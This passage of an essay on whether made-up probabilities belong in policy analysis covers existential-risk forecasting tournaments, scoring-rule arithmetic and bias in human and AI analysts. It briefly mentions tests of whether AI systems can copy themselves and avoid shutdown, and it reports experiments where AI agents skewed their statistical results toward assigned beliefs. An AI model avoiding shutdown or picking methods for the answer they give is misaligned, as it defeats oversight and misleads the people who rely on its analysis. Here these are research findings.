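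The form of the question can also change the answer. When the organisers asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 30 million. The public had much less practice with small probabilities than the superforecasters, so this gap doesn't measure the superforecasters' error. But a survey can't supply a usable *p* if its answers differ by a factor of 1.5 million depending on the wording.

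### Why so few people changed their minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reported "minimal convergence" between people with opposite views in the tournament, even though they worked from the same material and were paid to argue for months.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find their results easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views than if they weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule. On this explanation, participants did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where no result would embarrass them. People strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

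The participants' failure to converge is weak evidence that they were closed-minded, because people with different priors should still disagree widely after hearing weak arguments. Their misjudgement of other people's forecasts is better evidence, because they had spent four months talking to one another and had a financial incentive to judge those forecasts accurately.

The institute then ran a closer study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with eleven experts who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to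 0.12%. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason the groups still disagreed.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Finding them would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, while not finding them would reassure the concerned group. Yet the participants' own figures implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

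That result is better for the forecasters than it looks, because they could say in advance what would change their minds, which closed-minded people usually can't do. If both groups had expected one observable event to bring them together, they would probably have moved closer already. But a government that waits for the answer should expect most of the disagreement to remain.

Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe harm, such as a large fall in population or well-being, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

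These dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group began from the arrival of human beings, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Each side had a reference class after all, but neither could show that its own was the right one, and the choice between them depends on prior beliefs.

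### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record can't justify trusting an unexplained probability estimate for an unprecedented disaster, partly because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. If someone who is excellent at calling elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, most people would not start preparing. They also argue, with a supporting calculation, that even a long record on varied questions would fail to expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers.

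Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The exact forecaster always gives the true probability. The cautious forecaster does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she says 1% even when the truth is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that for the exact forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better average score, it would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

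The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The cautious forecaster's floor, ε, is 1%. Her average disadvantage per question, *g*, is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score, or 0.000025, and ε³/3 under the Brier score, or 0.00000033. These gaps are tiny because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below the floor, and her forecasts on those questions are off by less than a percentage point.

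Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. Luck then affects their scores separately, and the number of questions each must answer is

*N* = 1.645² × 2*v* ÷ *g*²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95% and *v* is the variance of a score on one question. That variance is 0.25 for the logarithmic score and about 0.04 for the Brier score. The formula gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower because they kept only the powers of ε, so on their own assumption the problem is somewhat worse than they said.

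But nobody who wanted to compare two forecasters would give them different questions. On the same questions, the forecasters give identical answers 99 times in 100 and receive identical scores, so most of the luck cancels. The formula becomes

*N* = 1.645² × *w* ÷ *g*²,

where *w* is the variance of the difference between their scores on one question. It is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 under the Brier score. The answer is now about 108,000 questions for the logarithmic score and 81,000 for the Brier score. An organiser who asked only about events with true probabilities below 1% would need about a thousand.

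Asking a thousand questions about rare events would be a large project but a possible one, and a forecaster who exaggerates grossly would be easier to catch. If she correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% probability, the chance that none of them happens is only 5%. A lower floor requires more questions. With a floor of 0.1%, it would take about 11,000 questions on events rarer than that.

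Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this sort of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable," but their main argument, about dissimilar questions, still holds. Organisers could ask about a thousand rare floods, bank failures and factory explosions, but not about a thousand human extinctions. A forecaster might be accurate about all the floods and still exaggerate the danger from AI a hundredfold.

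A short record can also mislead in the other direction. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. The first catastrophe takes 50 years on average, and until then forecasters who say almost 0% will have better records than those who correctly say 2%. Under the logarithmic score, the correct forecaster loses about 0.02 in each quiet year. In the year of the disaster, the correct forecaster loses 3.9 and one who said 0.01% loses 9.2. A government that chose its advisers by their scores during the quiet years would have chosen the less accurate forecasters.

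### What the tournament's early results show

Before the tournament, its organisers warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

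Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. On each test, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. If the tests were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply these four ratios, to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. They aren't independent, because all four results reflect the same surprise at how fast language models improved, so the fair ratio may be little more than that for a single test.

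The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, and this made them more accurate only on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

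Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple formula that predicted no change, or one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula.

The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who insisted on using the estimates should prefer those of the superforecasters. They based that advice on earlier research in which trained forecasters did better than specialists, but in the tournament the superforecasters had no general advantage and did worse on AI.

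Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that governments could instead use forecasts of AI milestones, where results arrive soon enough to test forecasters' skill. These forecasts have a poor record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites top forecasters who in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous questions in mathematics) that year. These errors did come to light quickly, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted from milestones.

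### Are the estimates too high or too low?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe that AI will change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Among AI safety researchers, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Many forecasters belong to communities already worried about extinction, and some may have taken up forecasting because they were worried about AI.

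Who is selected can push an estimate up or down. Sempere belongs to a forecasting group, Samotsvety, that expects more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters the institute recruited. He adds that forecasters may be too used to slow technological change. In its study of 22 people, the institute found the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement. Their 25% estimate reflects the views of people already known to be concerned, and is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think.

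Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the scoring rules. Someone who says 0% for an event that then happens receives an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so they think an uncertain forecaster will report the higher end of a range to be safe. This argument is mistaken if the goal is to calculate expected value. A forecaster who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%, which is also the right number to multiply by the loss.

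The early results don't settle the matter, because people can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still overestimate how dangerous it will be. Connecting the two requires asking forecasters how their estimates of danger depend on the speed of progress.

### Forecasts that depend on conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a less extreme event than extinction. The institute surveyed its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by then.

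A regulator who accepts these answers and then sees rapid progress has a reason to raise the estimate, and can say by how much. But the estimates for slow and rapid progress differ by a factor of 5, far less than the differences between participants in the 2022 tournament. Evidence about the speed of AI could therefore change the decision for someone near the borderline without changing it for most others.

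A study of epidemics is closer to the laboratory rule. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain scores on tests of biological skill. The experts also underestimated what existing models could do. A minister could combine test results with the experts' conditional estimates and reach a figure above 0.3%. If such an epidemic cost $10 trillion, the laboratory rule would gain $1 billion a year at 0.3% and $13 billion at 1.5%. The 0.3% is still a judgement, but the increase depends partly on whether models reach those scores, which anyone can check.

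A cost-benefit analysis also requires an estimate of what would happen without the rule, and most published estimates don't provide that. Some members of the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe unlikely because they expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first. The median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A critic who cited the panel's low estimates as a reason to have no rules would be relying on forecasts that assumed some regulation. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader suggested that AI has no clear baseline because companies make their products controllable for commercial reasons. An analyst can include that commercial work in the baseline and leave out only the proposed rule, but forecasters must then estimate the risk under those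 specific conditions.

AI systems now produce such estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026 that median was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with 2% from the median expert on the panel. The individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of ordinary questions that July, but Narayanan and Kapoor's point about elections and aliens applies to models as much as to people. The models have also learned from text that includes human estimates, so agreement among them is poor evidence that they are right.

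Alexander reports that the AI systems of a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that in late 2026 specialists still thought them behind the best superforecasters. Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a minister who needs to know what a rule causes. Governments often tighten laboratory rules after a series of accidents, so pandemics might be more common in countries with strict rules even though the rules prevent some. Nobody can rerun history with a different rule, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the outcomes.

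### What the numbers are good for

Defenders of using forecasts in policy reply that critics also make forecasts, but less openly. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader may fairly ask by how much and how they know, so doubt about probabilities weakens their claim too.

The defenders also value how estimates change. In December 2021 the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The users' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still saying that no invasion would come. Russian forces invaded on 24 February. These estimates show that a probability for a single event can be useful, but the forecasters could follow troop movements and official statements, and they had many earlier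 wars to compare. There is much less agreement about what evidence would show that extinction from AI was becoming more likely.

Stating beliefs as numbers can also reveal an inconsistency before any outcome is known. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI cyberattack will shut down a national power grid, and that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand means her current estimate should be at least one in 100,000, ten times what she gave. She has to change at least one of the three numbers, and she would have had no reason to notice the problem if she had called them "negligible," "unlikely" and "worrying."

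### Probability and confidence

Two people can give the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish a probability from the confidence behind it, which they divide into the quality of the evidence, the range of views reasonable people hold, and how much new information might change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI rest on weak evidence and that reasonable people's views of the risk vary widely.

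Alexander holds that a probability doesn't describe how much a person knows and doesn't have to. For someone who doesn't know whether a coin has two heads or two tails, the chance that it lands heads is 50%, the same as for a fair coin. That person should treat the two coins alike when betting on the first toss. After one toss of each, the chance of heads is still 50% for the fair coin but either 0% or 100% for the other.

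Some researchers prefer to show how much is unknown by reporting a range of probabilities. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die on which one face certainly has a star and three more might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and CSET recommends reporting both figures, which it calls "belief" and "plausibility." For the laboratory rule, the range for *p* might be 0.01% to 1%. This shows the uncertainty more clearly than a single estimate of 0.505%, but the result could be anything from a loss of $1.9 billion a year to a gain of $8 billion, and the minister would need a further decision rule to choose.

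A government's confidence in its estimate matters when it can learn more before it acts. Suppose two ministers both put *p* at 0.505%. One has an excellent record of past accidents that points to exactly that figure. The other thinks that *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Both should expect the rule to gain about $3 billion a year. If an inquiry could establish the true figure, the first minister would learn nothing. The second would keep the rule if *p* were 1%, gaining $8 billion, and drop it if *p* were 0.01%, avoiding a loss. The second minister's expected gain would rise to $4 billion a year, so the inquiry would be worth almost $1 billion for each year that the rule was in question. Economists use the term "value of information" for how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by resolving an uncertainty first. For extinction from AI, such an inquiry is hard to design, since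 answering even one of the best questions that the 22 participants found would close only a twentieth of the gap between them.

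## Do prior beliefs shape numbers more than they shape words?

A minister who distrusts an invented probability for the laboratory rule could ask for a written assessment instead. That would help only if an author's beliefs shape prose less than they shape figures. Researchers have studied how beliefs affect both, but seldom in regulatory agencies. Most of the evidence comes from social scientists who worked from the same dataset and from experiments on students, the public and national security staff. An Environmental Protection Agency exercise on air pollution and some experiments with people in or applying to international organisations come closest to regulation.

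### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same surveys from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the team found, and each team had to submit its analysis plan before running its models.

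The teams produced 1,253 estimates. A quarter were negative and statistically significant, 17% were positive and significant, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that it could not be tested with the data.

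There was little sign that each team found what it expected. Breznau and colleagues had asked the researchers beforehand about their attitudes to immigration and whether they believed the hypothesis, and neither was significantly associated with the results. Researchers' characteristics, including their expertise, explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the estimates.

One of the organisers later changed his mind about this. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) pointed out that the first analysis had held the teams' design choices constant. If political views work by influencing those choices, holding them constant hides the effect, much as comparing only people with equally damaged lungs would hide the harm from smoking. Without those controls, the estimates of pro-immigration teams were 0.085 higher than those of anti-immigration teams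 (standard error 0.031), which is the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the estimates. Five design choices accounted for about two thirds of the gap, including whether to measure immigration by the foreign-born share of the population or by yearly net arrivals.

Only nine of the 71 teams with numerical results were anti-immigration, however, and the raw gap was just 0.033. It grew when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of the disciplines had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the ideological pattern. With the four teams restored, the effect was no longer significant. According to the essay *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*,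 Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions and found a significant effect in 88% of them. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau denied making any coding error and stood by their conclusions.

Two pairs of researchers analyzed the same data on whether beliefs affect results, checked their answers in many ways, and still disagreed. The effect depends on how an analyst classifies four teams, so it is weak evidence that ideology drove the findings. But nine teams are too few to rule out an effect.

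The teams' estimates were closer together than their conclusions suggest. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, calculated that 90% of the estimates implied a change in support of less than 4% of a standard deviation for each unit of immigration. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, noted that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because they had used several measures of immigration and six of policy support, and that much of the variation was between models run by the same team. In their *Reply to Mathur et al* (2023), the organisers accepted the point about size but noted how many teams had still declared the hypothesis supported.

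In Breznau and colleagues' study, the teams' words varied more than their numbers. The share of a team's own tests that backed its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so teams with similar figures often reached different conclusions. The comparison slightly exaggerates the variation in words, because the organisers allowed only three conclusions, and a small difference in the estimates could move a team from one to another.

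### Analysts with assigned beliefs

Nobody can assign political views to human researchers at random, but experimenters can do something similar with AI agents. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, put the immigration question and three others to agents that differed only in a short paragraph stating a belief. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the hundred to report. Agents with opposite beliefs about immigration reported effects 0.020 apart on average, 72% of the gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for 42 of the human teams. (The human figure comes from the same disputed data.)

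In the first round the two groups' results hardly differed. They diverged as the groups decided what to try next, and diverged further when the groups picked the result to report. A gap of 0.008 appeared even after the experimenters shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. Reviewers would have missed most of this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and at least two of three human experts passed 31 of the 40 they read.

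A belief alone sometimes has less influence. In almost 5,000 runs on three other datasets, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found only a modest difference between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and agents told that it was implausible. Telling agents to look for support had a much larger effect. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the prompt that most encouraged a search for confirmation than under the most sceptical prompt. The agents in the immigration experiment had to explore a hundred models before choosing, which may have given their beliefs more opportunities to affect the result.

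Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, relied on beliefs the agents already had. Four agents analysed invented records of 20,000 patients in which an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled alcohol in some runs and Covid-19 vaccination in others. One agent, GLM-5.2, found harm in every alcohol run but in only 12% of the vaccine runs.

That difference might be reasonable, since anyone with good grounds for thinking vaccines safe should want stronger evidence of harm. Yang tested this with two datasets in which the same statistical adjustment was a mistake. When the adjustment hid a real harm, GLM-5.2 preferred it in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs. When it produced a false harm, the agent preferred it in none of the vaccine runs and 20% of the alcohol runs. A belief about vaccines can justify doubting a result, but not choosing a method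 because of the result it gives. Another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same yes-or-no answer in the medical task whatever the label.

Prior beliefs also affect how people check their work. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, ran an experiment on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. In a programming test, a simple mistake gave some applicants the result they expected and others a surprising one. Applicants were 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the result surprised them. A supporter of the laboratory rule will probably recheck the spreadsheet after calculating a loss, but may not after calculating a gain.

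### How readers treat figures they dislike

An honest analysis can still fail if its readers accept only the figures that suit them. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The experimenters varied which research method went with which finding. Students on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted, and afterwards said they held their original view more strongly.

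The ratings are partly defensible, because someone with good reasons for a belief should suspect a study that contradicts it. The hardening of views is more troubling, but later work has weakened the evidence that it happens. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) found hardening when people described how their own views had changed, but not when the experimenters measured attitudes before and after. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one modelled on the death penalty study, and found that people on both sides moved towards the evidence.

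Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether skill with numbers protects against this bias. They showed 1,111 Americans a small table of invented results. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* sets out one version, which compares cities with and without gun control. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the table favours gun control.

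People who scored higher on a numeracy test were better at reading a table of numbers when it described a skin cream. When the same numbers described gun control, numeracy helped mainly if the right answer suited the reader's politics. Among less numerate people, those whose politics the data favoured were about 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose politics it contradicted. Among highly numerate people, the difference was about 45 points. If that held generally, trained economists might be among the worst people to ask about a politically disputed rule.

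Greater numerical ability probably doesn't increase politically motivated reasoning. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results among independent attempts to replicate the effect. The count depends on how success is defined. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), one of the six failures, reported reproducing the effect among 746 western Europeans but did not find greater polarisation among the most numerate.

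Stagnaro and colleagues then ran the largest test, on a representative sample of 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Numeracy helped people read the table equally whether or not they liked the answer, but they were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to read it correctly when it favoured their political side. After the researchers adjusted for each person's prior belief about the policy, the political difference was 8.1 points, and agreement with that belief added another 6.1. Neither politics nor prior belief should have affected the answer, because the task was only to say what the table showed.

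In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri report experiments on staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Ideology also biased how these officials read data. Discussion among colleagues seemed to reduce some of the biases tested.

None of these experiments gave a comparison group the same evidence in prose. They show that beliefs distort how people read numbers, but a critic of numbers also has to show that prose is less prone to this distortion.

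### What readers make of "likely"

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. As he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tries to avoid this by publishing definitions of phrases such as "very likely", which means a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the phrases on readers in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that people took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning. In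 a 2012 American study, they had also found that people's interpretations varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Readers' prior beliefs can therefore affect how they interpret a phrase, even when the writer chose it neutrally.

Expressing probabilities in words also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them into categories like those intelligence analysts express in words. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Most of the questions concerned events within months, so the result does not show that anyone can tell a 0.1% chance of an unprecedented pandemic from a 0.2% chance.

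The verbal categories are too broad to be much use for rare disasters. The IPCC's phrase for the lowest probabilities, "exceptionally unlikely," covers everything from 0 to 1%. Both analysts of the laboratory rule could sign a memo calling a pandemic exceptionally unlikely, even though only one thinks the rule is worth its cost. The minister reading the memo would not see that the analysts disagree, and would have to fill in a probability based on his or her own prior beliefs.

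### Risk matrices

Many organisations compromise between numbers and words by using a risk matrix, a table that sorts hazards by broad grades of probability and severity and gives each cell a label such as "low" or "high." Tony Cox proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a table can rank hazards in the wrong order.

Suppose a risk matrix scores probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard below 0.5 on both is low, one above 0.5 on both is high, and the rest are medium. Suppose also that every hazard's two scores add up to 0.75, so more probable hazards are less severe. A hazard with probability 0.6 and severity 0.15 is medium, and its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low, although its expected loss is larger, at 0.14.

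In this example, every hazard the matrix rates low has a higher expected loss than every hazard it rates medium. Expected loss is *s* × (0.75 − *s*), where *s* is the severity. It is above 0.125 when *s* is between 0.25 and 0.5, the range the matrix rates low, and below 0.125 for every medium hazard. Using the matrix to decide which hazards to tackle first would therefore be worse than choosing at random.

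The proof requires more probable hazards to be less severe, which is common, since minor laboratory accidents happen far more often than disasters. Adding rows and columns reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them. Cox also calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Prior beliefs influence a matrix too, because someone has to choose the grades and the boundaries between them.

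### A direct comparison

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, came closer to comparing numbers with words directly. National security professionals read descriptions of risky operations, with the chances stated in numbers for some and in words for others. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information, contrary to critics' predictions that precise figures would make decision-makers rash.

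The result was different when respondents had to estimate the chances themselves. Giving their estimates as numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. So numbers seem to make readers more careful but some estimators less careful. The experiment did not measure whether respondents' political views affected one format more than the other, which is what the objection claims, but it does suggest paying more attention to who produces the estimate and how.

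### Remedies

One remedy is to break a hard question into easier ones, as the laboratory analyst did with the chain from accident to pandemic. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) with 280 people and ten quantities. Multiplying separate estimates improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people knew little about it. Otherwise it often made the answers worse. The probability of a laboratory pandemic is extreme and poorly known, which favours breaking it up, but each link is another number that a biased analyst can adjust.

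How a risk is divided into parts can also affect the estimate. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students put the chance that a randomly selected death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73%. An analyst who asks experts about five separate ways a virus could escape will probably get a higher total than one who asks about escape in general.

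Structured elicitation sets rules for asking experts for estimates. Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts on questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Over 20 questions, about two true answers should fall outside an expert's range. If eight do, the expert is overconfident and will get little or no weight in the final estimate. Among accurate experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight, because a regulator learns nothing from a range wide enough to include everything. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the method in 2017, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the others to check them. The weighted estimates usually did better than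 a simple average of the experts' estimates.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer privately, see the group's anonymous answers and discuss the differences, then answer privately again. The organisers average the final figures. Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tried it with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Discussion improved the answers, partly by revealing that people had understood the questions differently, and the group averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers.

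The EPA has used expert elicitation in its regulatory work. Preventing deaths from fine particles in the air accounts for up to 90% of the monetary benefits in its analyses of air rules, so Henry Roman and colleagues (2008) interviewed 12 leading experts for the agency about how many deaths cleaner air would prevent. The experts' answers suggested larger benefits than the agency had been using, but also wider uncertainty. These experts could draw on large studies of real populations, which experts on laboratory pandemics lack. A good score on test questions about ordinary accidents would not show that the pandemic experts' estimates of *p* are sound.

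Analysts can also commit themselves to a method before they see the results. The best evidence that this affects results comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers began to register their main outcome in advance in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Treatments and trial methods also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

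Committing to a plan early does less to reduce honest differences in method. The 73 immigration teams submitted their plans first and still produced a wide range of results. In the AI experiments, Miao and colleagues found a similar gap between opposing beliefs even after fixing exactly what quantity the agents should estimate. More detailed instructions helped in Yang's experiments, where the difference between GLM-5.2's alcohol and vaccine conclusions fell from 88 percentage points to 72 when the instructions stated what effect to measure, and to 54 when they also identified the misleading variables.

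A registered plan would not stop a biased estimate of *p*, because anyone who knows the other figures for the laboratory rule can work out beforehand which values of *p* make the rule pass. Getting the estimate from people who haven't seen the cost would help more.

### Alexander's defence of invented numbers

All these remedies take time and money, and officials often have to decide without them. In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), Scott Alexander argued that even a made-up number can improve on intuition. His example was a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm to 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive then has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Most doctors guess about 80%, because they overlook how rare the disease is.

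If a doctor forgets the 1% and makes up 3% instead, Bayes' rule gives her about 20%, which is wrong but much closer to the truth than 80%. Even an invented 10% gives 48%. The calculation helps because it makes her take account of the disease's rarity, and a rough figure is enough for that. Alexander requires the invented number to be less wrong than the intuition it replaces.

The doctor can be fairly confident of meeting that condition, because she knows that most women don't have breast cancer, and others have measured how well the test works. An official who makes up *p* for the laboratory rule can't be. Instinct might do better than the arithmetic, and without a record of similar decisions nobody can compare the errors of the two. The arithmetic still prevents some mistakes unrelated to *p*, such as forgetting that the rule removes only a tenth of the danger.

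The main reply to Alexander is that other people may trust the number without knowing that someone invented it. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement, because figures look impersonal. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed cost-benefit analysis partly to defend its dams and other water projects against powerful opponents. In Porter's account, even inaccurate numbers gave officials authority.

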